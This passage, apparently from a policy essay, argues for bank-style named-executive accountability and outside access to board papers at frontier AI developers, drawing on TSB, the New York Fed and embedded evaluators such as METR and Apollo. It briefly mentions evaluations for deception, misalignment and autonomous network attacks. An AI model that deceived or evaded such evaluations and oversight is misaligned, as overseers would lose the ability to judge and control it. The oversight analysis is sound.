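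| Chair of the board's safety committee | What the committee received and what it asked for | Whether members saw the evidence behind the main claims |

The fifth signature, from the chair of the risk committee, would be new to most technology companies, but British banks already treat that chair as a senior manager. The chair would answer for how the committee did its work, not for running the tests. The same five people should sign before staff use the model internally, perhaps on a shorter form.

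To make these signatures enforceable, a law would have to require a regulator to approve or at least register the five people, and set binding rules for the company. Banks already have both. The PRA could act against Abarca because TSB had broken the PRA's outsourcing rules, but a developer's safety framework is largely the company's own promise, apart from what some AI laws now require. Without such a law, a company could still publish the five names and discipline executives who sign carelessly, but it would be judging its own management.

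Rosenbacke and colleagues, who are independent researchers, based in Lund, or at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, propose something close to this for AI developers. They want a named person to be responsible for every decision. They also want each developer to publish a governance map showing who can stop a training run or release, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. They think a company could publish its map now, without waiting for its rivals, because the map discloses nothing about how the models work. That seems right, and an outsider could learn more from such a map than from a general description of a safety committee.

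### Reasonable steps when nobody is sure

An AI executive might object that "reasonable" means little when experts disagree about the tests. A bank's technology chief can draw on decades of failed system migrations, but the head of testing at a frontier developer may be using a method that is only months old.

In the TSB notice, the PRA judged how Abarca treated the evidence he had, and the phrase "range of reasonable responses" allows for more than one acceptable answer. On that approach, a head of testing could be at fault if she knew a test was unfinished and signed as though it had been completed, but she would not be at fault merely because a model later did something no test had predicted.

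An executive who attested only that Apollo had found low rates of bad behaviour in GPT-6 Astra would omit Apollo's warning that those rates were not substantial evidence, even though including it would take only one more sentence. Abarca's paragraph left out the suppliers' caveats in much the same way.

Disagreement needs similar treatment. Suppose the head of testing puts the chance of a serious incident in the first month at 1%, and an outside tester puts it at 10%. There may be no accepted way to decide between the two estimates before the launch. The chief executive could start with a few hundred customers, release the model without its riskiest tool, or explain in writing why he finds the lower estimate more convincing. A regulator could accept any of these, but should be less willing to accept a full release with no sign that the chief executive had noticed the higher estimate.

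An executive could meet this standard by recording and answering every doubt, and still release a model that most experts thought too dangerous. On its own, a duty to take reasonable steps will mostly improve how executives explain their decisions, so it has to be combined with limits on the risk itself.

### Who ends up with the blame

People inside these companies may worry that a named-executive rule would punish the wrong person. The head of testing signs the results, so she is the easiest to blame if they prove wrong, even if the chief executive fixed the launch date and gave her four days to test. The responsibilities map can prevent some of this if it matches each person's responsibility to their power. If she can't delay a release, she should answer only for the accuracy of her report, and whoever limited testing to four days should answer for that decision.

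A committee decision need not prevent a regulator from holding an individual executive to account. At TSB the board had ultimate oversight, a sub-committee could authorise the migration, and an executive team was to start it. The PRA did not need to identify a single person who had approved the migration. Abarca's statement made him responsible for checking that SABIS was ready, and the PRA examined how he had done so. Several people can each answer for a different part of the same release in this way, and the company can still be liable for the whole.

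The worry about defensiveness is better supported. Every business head at TSB had to sign an attestation that their area was ready, and apart from Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS, the attestations were identical. A director who read them all would have learned who had signed but almost nothing about what each person had checked. Lawyers at an AI developer would probably produce a standard form within a month. Each executive should therefore have to explain in their own words what evidence the statement depends on, what was unfinished, and what would have made them refuse to sign.

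Executives may also become too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. At a frontier developer, the rule may be meant to encourage some extra caution before a release, but a manager could do harm by delaying an urgent security fix because it also needed a signature. The company could let one person approve such a fix immediately and have the others review it within two days.

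Some good candidates might refuse the job. Firms told HM Treasury that personal accountability puts off recruits from abroad, particularly Americans, and few people are qualified to run safety testing at a frontier developer. But an executive who takes the job and then declines to sign for a particular model gives the board a clear warning that is difficult to leave out of the minutes.

The small number of cases is the hardest problem to answer. Suppose an AI executive earns $2 million a year and holds shares worth $500 million. A fine on the PRA's formula would be $300,000 before any discount, while a successful release that raised the share price by 1% would add $5 million to the value of those shares. If one investigation in 15 ends in a fine, the expected fine for an executive under investigation is about $20,000. A ban from the industry would worry the executive much more, so a regime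 for AI developers would probably need the power to impose one, and an investigator able to finish within a year or so.

The requirement to name an executive would also have to cover decisions that nobody regards as a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI agent to have a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless renewed. If OpenAI had followed that rule in July 2026, the agents in its cyber evaluations would have had an owner, and the staff who restarted the tests on 7 July would have known whose approval they needed.

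## What outsiders can demand to see

A company could name an owner for every agent and an executive for every release without disclosing those names to anyone outside. Banks can't withhold such records from examiners, who have a right to see them. Outsiders' access to AI developers' records varies. The European Commission can demand a lot, American states mostly receive summaries, and a few outside researchers see whatever the companies agree to show them.

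### Europe

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules. A developer whose model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale, must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The Act gives little detail on how to comply, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market.

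The Model Report has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It also has to explain how the company decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. No other rule comes so close to requiring a deployment file. But the company writes the explanation itself, and "the committee reviewed the test results and approved the release" might be enough. The code doesn't clearly require the report to mention any objection from the head of testing.

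The chapter also requires companies to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. A board committee could oversee it, named executives could manage it, and internal auditors could check their work. This allocation resembles a British bank's responsibilities map, except that no regulator approves the people the AI company names.

Companies must keep detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Under the Act itself, the Commission can demand any further information it needs to check compliance. This power probably covers committee minutes or a written objection, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. But the Commission must specify what it wants, and an official who doesn't know an objection exists is unlikely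 to ask for it.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. The public gets far less than the AI Office, because companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

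California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

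The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some papers that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A developer that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security must describe the redaction and keep the full version for five years. Developers have no general duty to send the state their board packs or minutes.

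SB 53 does, however, create one kind of board paper. Large developers must let safety staff report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law anonymously within the company, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. These warnings should therefore reach the board even if a manager would prefer they didn't. An ordinary objection, such as a tester's request for another week, probably wouldn't count unless the tester believed the danger was catastrophic.

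The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, that is about 13 minutes of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. OpenAI has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company.

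New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's model of published frameworks and incident reports, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also sets up an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks. The office's staff will work alongside people who know how to read a risk committee's papers, but the Act doesn't seem to give the office a bank examiner's general right to see them.

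Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could reveal more than another published document. To check whether the right person approved a release and had the required evidence, an auditor needs to see the dated approval and the papers that person had at the time. How much the auditor sees will depend on whether she tests the company's procedure or particular decisions, and on who picks those decisions. If she only has to confirm that a safety committee exists, for example, she might not need to read its minutes.

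### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator.

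The companies also agreed to have an independent board committee. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the people running the controls and the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. If companies do this properly, directors will regularly read a paper that management didn't write, which would be an improvement on relying on the chief executive's account.

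But the accord gives nobody outside the company a right to read that paper or the minutes of the discussion about it. It carries no penalty for breaches, and the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method, though the signatories will meet to agree on standards. One company's auditor could read every deployment file and another's could test only the monitoring software, and both companies could claim to have complied. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and drafting those rules would be the time to settle what an auditor may read.

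| Rule | What outsiders receive | Does it reach board packs, minutes and dissent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | A Model Report for the AI Office; summaries for the public | Possibly, if the Commission asks for them |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports; some summaries and incident reports for the state | No general right; staff warnings of serious danger go to directors |
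| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks; incident reports for the state | Apparently not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor must test |
| White House accord | Nothing guaranteed | The board committee gets auditors' reports, but outsiders have no right to them |

### Demands after an accident

Officials can usually demand more once they are investigating a particular company. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Such demands can cover internal papers that no AI law requires a company to publish.

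Outsiders don't always get what they demand, though. In its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state already had an information-sharing agreement with OpenAI and is now suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce relevant minutes and messages. The state would then see those papers only after the attack, whereas a bank examiner might have read them in June.

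### What Anthropic shows METR

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did so because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions.

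Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

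Anthropic compared METR's access to supervisors placing permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair for daily contact with staff, but METR's access is defined by what a risk assessment team can see, and that team may never see the papers for directors. If the team recommends a delay and hears only that the chief executive said no, METR may not learn his reasons either. None of the published terms mention board packs or minutes. METR can at least ask, since Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues.

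METR had already reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic shared. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone trying to settle this disagreement would need the papers in which Anthropic judged that the models hadn't crossed it, including any doubts its staff raised.

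METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold who approved a release or whether anyone objected, because a competitor couldn't learn how to train a model from either.

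### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are narrower. The company presents them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge.

Transluce is the only one of the four whose published terms clearly include documents written to justify a decision. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar problems. Transluce may read the documentation for OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so it could ask for the Safety Advisory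 Group's recommendation on one release and report whether OpenAI shared it. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn little about a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI holds it back. The Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement for the committee's members, because managers will not have condensed the findings.

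Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

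Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she opposed a release and her manager removed the objection from the file. OpenAI might decline to confirm this, and Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had declined. Apollo would need an earlier draft of the file to establish the facts independently, but its published terms don't give it a right to one.

METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to inspection, because its main audience is OpenAI's own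 researchers.

### Papers that lawyers have written

Anthropic doesn't let METR see legally privileged information. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a test result doesn't become privileged just because someone sent it to a lawyer.

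A company normally loses legal privilege over advice if it shows the advice to an outsider. Suppose a lawyer warns the directors in a memo that releasing a model before a test is finished could make the company liable for an attack. If the company shows the memo to an evaluator and someone later sues over such an attack, a court may order the company to give that person the memo too. Most American courts don't let companies share advice with one outsider and withhold it from others, even if the first outsider promised secrecy. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states ruled this way in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), where the outsider was the government.

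Banks have an exception under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress passed in 2006. A bank can give its supervisor a privileged paper, such as a lawyer's memo, in the course of supervision and still withhold it from everyone else, including the bank's opponents in court.

AI developers don't seem to have an equivalent of the banking rule. California exempts the reports that companies send to the state under SB 53 from public records requests, which keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining them that way, but a court could still order their disclosure. The accord is voluntary, so it can't change the law of privilege. Even if Congress copied the banking rule for a future AI regulator, it would have to add private evaluators such as METR explicitly, because the existing rule covers only public authorities.

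Anthropic's exclusion is therefore reasonable, but it could keep much of the record from the evaluator if lawyers help to write most of the papers about a difficult release. Companies can reduce this problem by putting legal advice in a separate annex. The evaluator could then read the test results, the recommendation and the objections, while the memo about liability stays with the directors. An index with the date and author of each withheld paper would help her judge whether the company had applied the exclusion too broadly.

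### Should outsiders read board papers?

Embedded evaluators can already learn a great deal about a model without reading board papers, but test results don't show how the company weighed them. Two developers could find the same weakness in a safeguard. One might release its model because an expert had shown that the weakness was hard to exploit, the other because it had promised a customer a release date. Their published results could look identical, and only the papers behind each decision would show the different reasons.

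Board papers are also quick to read. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". One person could read the committee papers for a single release in a day or two and would then know which logs to examine more closely.

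Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. A board pack may contain fundraising plans, salaries and possible takeovers as well as safety results, and Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, so a leaked page could affect the share price. But an evaluator doesn't need the whole pack, and could read the pages about one release on the company's premises without taking copies. For the public, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company should always disclose that a decision record exists, and give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds.

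Directors might also speak less freely, as newer Federal Reserve officials did once they knew that the public would read their words. Managers might write papers to impress the evaluator, as banks have learned to do with their examiners. I expect a confidential reader to do less of this harm than publication would. Lawyers already edit minutes with courts in mind, and an evaluator who can't pass the minutes to a plaintiff gives lawyers little more reason to edit.

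The most difficult objection is that officials could become responsible for business decisions. If a supervisor reads a deployment file and says nothing before the company releases the model, the company can later claim that she saw no problem. She may then start asking for changes to protect herself, and executives may start waiting for her approval instead of deciding for themselves.

Reading files only after the release would avoid most of this, and is closer to how examiners review a bank's loans. But it can't stop a bad release, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor who can. A reasonable compromise would be to read ordinary files afterwards and reserve advance review for models at a company's highest risk level, under a law that specifies when the supervisor can block a release. The supervisor would have to give her decision in writing, and the company couldn't treat her silence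 as consent.

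## A worked example of reading one deployment file

An examiner who reads a file after a release usually starts without knowing whether anything went wrong. The deployment file in this example is invented, as are the company, its staff and every figure. The file has seven documents, though a real one might have hundreds. In the most worrying test, the model tries to break into a simulated company network without human help. Under the company's safety framework, a model that succeeds in 20% or more of its attempts needs stronger safeguards before release.

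| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Launch plan | Release on 24 April |
| 9 March | Test plan | 30 days of testing, from 16 March to 14 April |
| 6–14 April | Test logs | 100 trials over nine days |
| 15 April | Test report | 18 successes in 100 trials |
| 15 April, evening | Message from a tester to the head of testing | "18 is very close. Can we run more trials before this goes up?" |
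| 17 April | Board pack | "Network attack test: below threshold" |
| 20 April | Committee minutes | The committee "noted the report" and approved the release |

The company released the model on 24 April. Nothing in the seven documents shows which safeguards it used, or whether anyone answered the tester.

### What 18 out of 100 means

The 18% in the test report is an estimate. Another 100 trials of the same model might produce 14 successes or 23 by chance. The examiner can calculate which true success rates are compatible with 18 successes in 100 trials.

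If the true rate is p, the results of repeated 100-trial tests will spread around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ 100), and about 95% of them will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The examiner's 95% interval contains every value of p for which 18% falls inside that range. The highest is about 26.7%, where the standard error is 4.4 percentage points and the bottom of the range is 26.7 − (1.96 × 4.4), or about 18%. The lowest is about 11.7%, where 1.96 standard errors is 6.3 points and the top of the range is 11.7 + 6.3, or 18%. The interval is therefore about 12% to 27%, which includes the threshold.

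A model with a true rate of exactly 20%, which needs the stronger safeguards, would score below the threshold in about 46% of such tests. The uncertainty may be larger if the trials were not independent. For example, if the model made ten attempts at each of ten networks, and beat a given network either nearly every time or hardly ever, the test would be closer to ten trials than to 100.

A director can't tell from the words "below threshold" whether the model succeeded once or 19 times, how many attempts it made, or that testing lasted nine days instead of 30. One sentence would have been enough: "The model succeeded in 18 of 100 trials in a shortened test, so its true rate could be above the 20% threshold."

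More trials might not have shown whether the model's true success rate was below the 20% threshold. At about 11 trials a day, the team would have run about 330 in 30 days. If the model had kept succeeding 18% of the time, the interval would have been about 14% to 23%, which still includes 20%. The team would have needed about 1,500 trials, or more than four months at that pace, to exclude 20%. But the longer test would have been much better at detecting a model well over the threshold. A model with a true rate of 25% would score below 20% in about 10% of 100-trial tests, but in less than 2% of 330-trial tests.

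The company could also have treated the model as over the threshold and added the stronger safeguards without waiting for a conclusive result.

### Do the records agree?

To test whether records agree, an examiner should check that they give the same figure, that their dates are consistent, and that they are about the same thing. She should also check whether one writer copied another.

The figures agree, because the logs and the report both show 18 successes, which is below 20. But testing began three weeks late, on 6 April, and the launch date did not move, which left too little time to complete the 30-day plan before launch.

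It is also unclear whether "the report" in the minutes means the full test report, with the 18 successes, or the line in the board pack. If the committee had only the line, the minutes are accurate but the directors never saw the score.

Suppose the company's system card also describes the model as below the threshold. Three documents would then agree, but if the minutes only repeat the pack and the system card only repeats the minutes, they are one piece of evidence. The logs are stronger evidence because software created them during the test.

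### Explaining the gaps

Someone may have left the score out of the pack to keep the directors from asking about it, or the company's form may allow only "below" or "above" for each test. Earlier drafts of the page and the packs for previous models would help the examiner tell which happened. If the last pack gave a score of "3 of 100" and this one gave only words, the examiner should ask who changed the format and when.

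The word "noted" might mean that the directors let the paper pass without a question, or it could be the secretary's usual word for any paper that doesn't need its own vote, even one they argued about for 20 minutes. The secretary's handwritten notes are the best evidence of which it was. If they no longer exist, the examiner can ask each director separately what the model scored. Directors who discussed a result so close to the threshold would probably remember that it was close.

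Testing took only nine days out of 30. Managers may have cut it short to protect the launch, or the team may have automated much of it and finished early. The detailed schedule behind the test plan would show how many trials the team meant to run. If it planned 100, the test was complete, but if it planned 300, two thirds were missing and someone should have recorded the reason.

The launch date is harder to interpret. Every large project needs a target date, so setting one before testing is normal. The date becomes a problem if nobody was prepared to move it. The most useful messages would be from the second half of March, when the model had not arrived for testing and managers could see that the plan no longer fitted the time available. The examiner should also ask for any customer contracts that promised delivery on 24 April.

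The tester's message shows that, two days before the pack went out, at least one person had noticed how close the result was. Her manager may have ignored her, or he may have told her in person that the company was going to use the stronger safeguards anyway, so the exact score no longer mattered. The examiner should interview the tester before the manager, ask her what happened next, and then check the system's settings for 24 April. If the stronger safeguards were on, the release was probably reasonable, although the directors still received a poor paper.

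Even before she has this extra evidence, the examiner can criticise the approval because the committee relied on a pack that omitted the score, the number of trials and the shortened test. She can't yet say that anyone hid the result, or that the company should have delayed the launch.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Change to the file | How the reading changes |
|---|---|
| The head of testing replies in writing that the stronger safeguards will be on | Someone considered the doubt and gave a reason that the examiner can check |
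| He replies, "No time, the pack goes tomorrow" | The schedule decided the matter, and there is now direct evidence of it |
| A director asks for the score, and the minutes record the answer | The committee knew that the result was close and accepted the risk |
| The tester sends her message on 22 April | It could not have influenced the pack or the committee, but someone still had two days to stop the release |
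| The model succeeds in five of 100 trials | The interval is about 2% to 11%, so "below threshold" is a fair summary |
| Managers postpone the launch by two weeks for another 150 trials | Test results could move the launch date |

The written reply would most change how an examiner reads the file, because it would show how the company weighed the risk. Even a weak reason, such as "no time", would be more useful than no answer.

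The postponement would count for less if the team had not fixed the number of extra trials in advance. A team that can stop whenever it likes can keep running trials until the running score happens to be below 20%. The examiner should look for a dated note of the planned number and compare that number with the number of trials in the logs.

If there had been only five successes, most of the other gaps would be minor. The launch date would still precede the tests, and the minutes would be just as brief, but neither would probably have affected the decision. An examiner who counted gaps without looking at the score would treat the two releases almost alike.

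### What happened when examiners had the papers

A sound criticism achieves little if the examiner's superiors don't act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, knew about the changes to its liquidity test but put off reviewing them. More direct evidence about how supervisors handle such findings comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises many of the largest American banks.

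In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the bank had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could question anyone, provided his report stayed secret. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, the 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses and managers who weakened findings through consensus and repeated vetting. Staff had noticed risks growing before the crisis and given long presentations about them, but Beim said nobody ended those meetings by proposing what to do next.

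Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the recordings became public in 2014.

Some of the recordings are about a January 2012 deal in which Goldman temporarily took over some shares from the Spanish bank Santander, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, the senior New York Fed official at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, the Fed officials moved on. They later discussed sending a letter of concern that wouldn't require Goldman to do anything,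 but it isn't clear from the recordings whether they sent it.

The New York Fed's general counsel had warned Silva against claiming powers the bank didn't have. If the deal was legal, the officials may have been right not to try to block it, even if that looks timid. But that doesn't explain why they failed to pursue the clause or Segarra's question about whether Goldman had done its anti-money-laundering checks.

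### A finding that changed on the way up

Segarra's main task was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, as Federal Reserve guidance recommended. The evidence seemed contradictory. Official minutes from December 2011 record a Goldman executive saying there was "no one policy per se". In April 2012 Segarra recorded the executive in charge of conflicts answering "No" when she asked whether the bank had a definition of a conflict. But in May, Silva emailed her that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts.

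Checking what each record covers makes these records easier to reconcile. ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* reports that the code covered employees' personal holdings but not conflicts from the firm's deals. Goldman therefore had a policy on some conflicts, but apparently not the firm-wide policy in the guidance. Morgan Stanley, which the New York Fed normally compared with Goldman, had a global policy with 20 examples.

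Silva suggested saying, as a compromise, that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. That may have been fairer than "no policy". But he pressed Segarra to change her conclusion before she submitted it, although she had said that her superiors could overrule her afterwards. If she had given in, the final papers might have contained no sign of a disagreement, whereas a later reader would have found both opinions if her superiors had overruled her in writing.

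A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve later rejected her finding. Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, presented this committee as a safeguard, because no single person or regional bank could make the final decision. This arrangement offers some protection if one official becomes too close to a bank. But Segarra never appeared before the committee, and the New York Fed would not say whether its members saw her evidence. They may have relied on a summary from the people who disagreed with her.

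The New York Fed said that it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, and that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. As ProPublica acknowledges, some colleagues found Segarra abrasive, and the recordings include her interrupting people. The recordings cover only a small part of her seven months at the New York Fed.

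In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), the Second Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claims against Silva and two other officials because the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover them. Her lawsuit therefore didn't settle who was right about Goldman.

Broader evidence comes from the Federal Reserve OIG's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016). The OIG, the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, surveyed staff who supervised large banks, and 737 of 1,029 replied. About 84% felt comfortable giving their opinions to their own manager, 54% to the management of their regional Reserve Bank, and 43% to the officials who made decisions for the whole system. Nineteen percent didn't share their views with those officials because they expected no action.

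An earlier internal review sounded much more reassuring. American Banker's *Fed Announces Supervision Changes Following Internal Probe* reports that 95% of the staff interviewed felt able to raise different opinions. The two studies asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Staff may also have been more candid in a survey that protected their anonymity. Both found that there was no formal process for passing dissenting views up.

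The Federal Reserve OIG also found that staff weren't sure whether senior officials wanted to hear about "close calls", where the evidence could support more than one rating. It recommended defining when to report them. An AI developer could do the same for test results. In the invented file, the result of 18 successes against a threshold of 20% would then have reached the committee as a close call, regardless of what the tester's manager thought of her message.

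### Reading several files

One file can show that a score was left out of a board pack, but not how often this happens. Suppose a company leaves out an important score in one pack in five. An examiner who picks one file at random has an 80% chance of finding no omission. If she picks ten, the chance of finding none falls to about 11%.

Reading several files also helps her interpret each one. If the committee "noted" every paper for two years, she can learn little about the April meeting from that word. If it usually "discussed and challenged" the test results, she has reason to ask why the wording changed. She can also see whether testers normally get written answers.

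The sample should include files from different teams. At the New York Fed, the OIG found one team with open discussion and another where some staff feared retaliation. In the second team, only three of the six people who answered the survey thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 67% of respondents across the New York Fed. Because so few had answered, the OIG interviewed 18 current and former members of the team, and more than a quarter said that fear of retaliation had kept them from sharing their views.

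A larger sample can also reveal a pattern in the scores. Suppose eight models scored between 17% and 19% and none scored between 20% and 22%. If a close result were equally likely to fall on either side of the 20% threshold, the chance of all eight falling below it would be one in 256. The teams might have stopped their tests while the score was still below the threshold, or the examiner might have picked only models released with ordinary safeguards, which would exclude every model that scored 20% or more and received stronger ones. To check, she needs the files for those models too, and for any the company held back.
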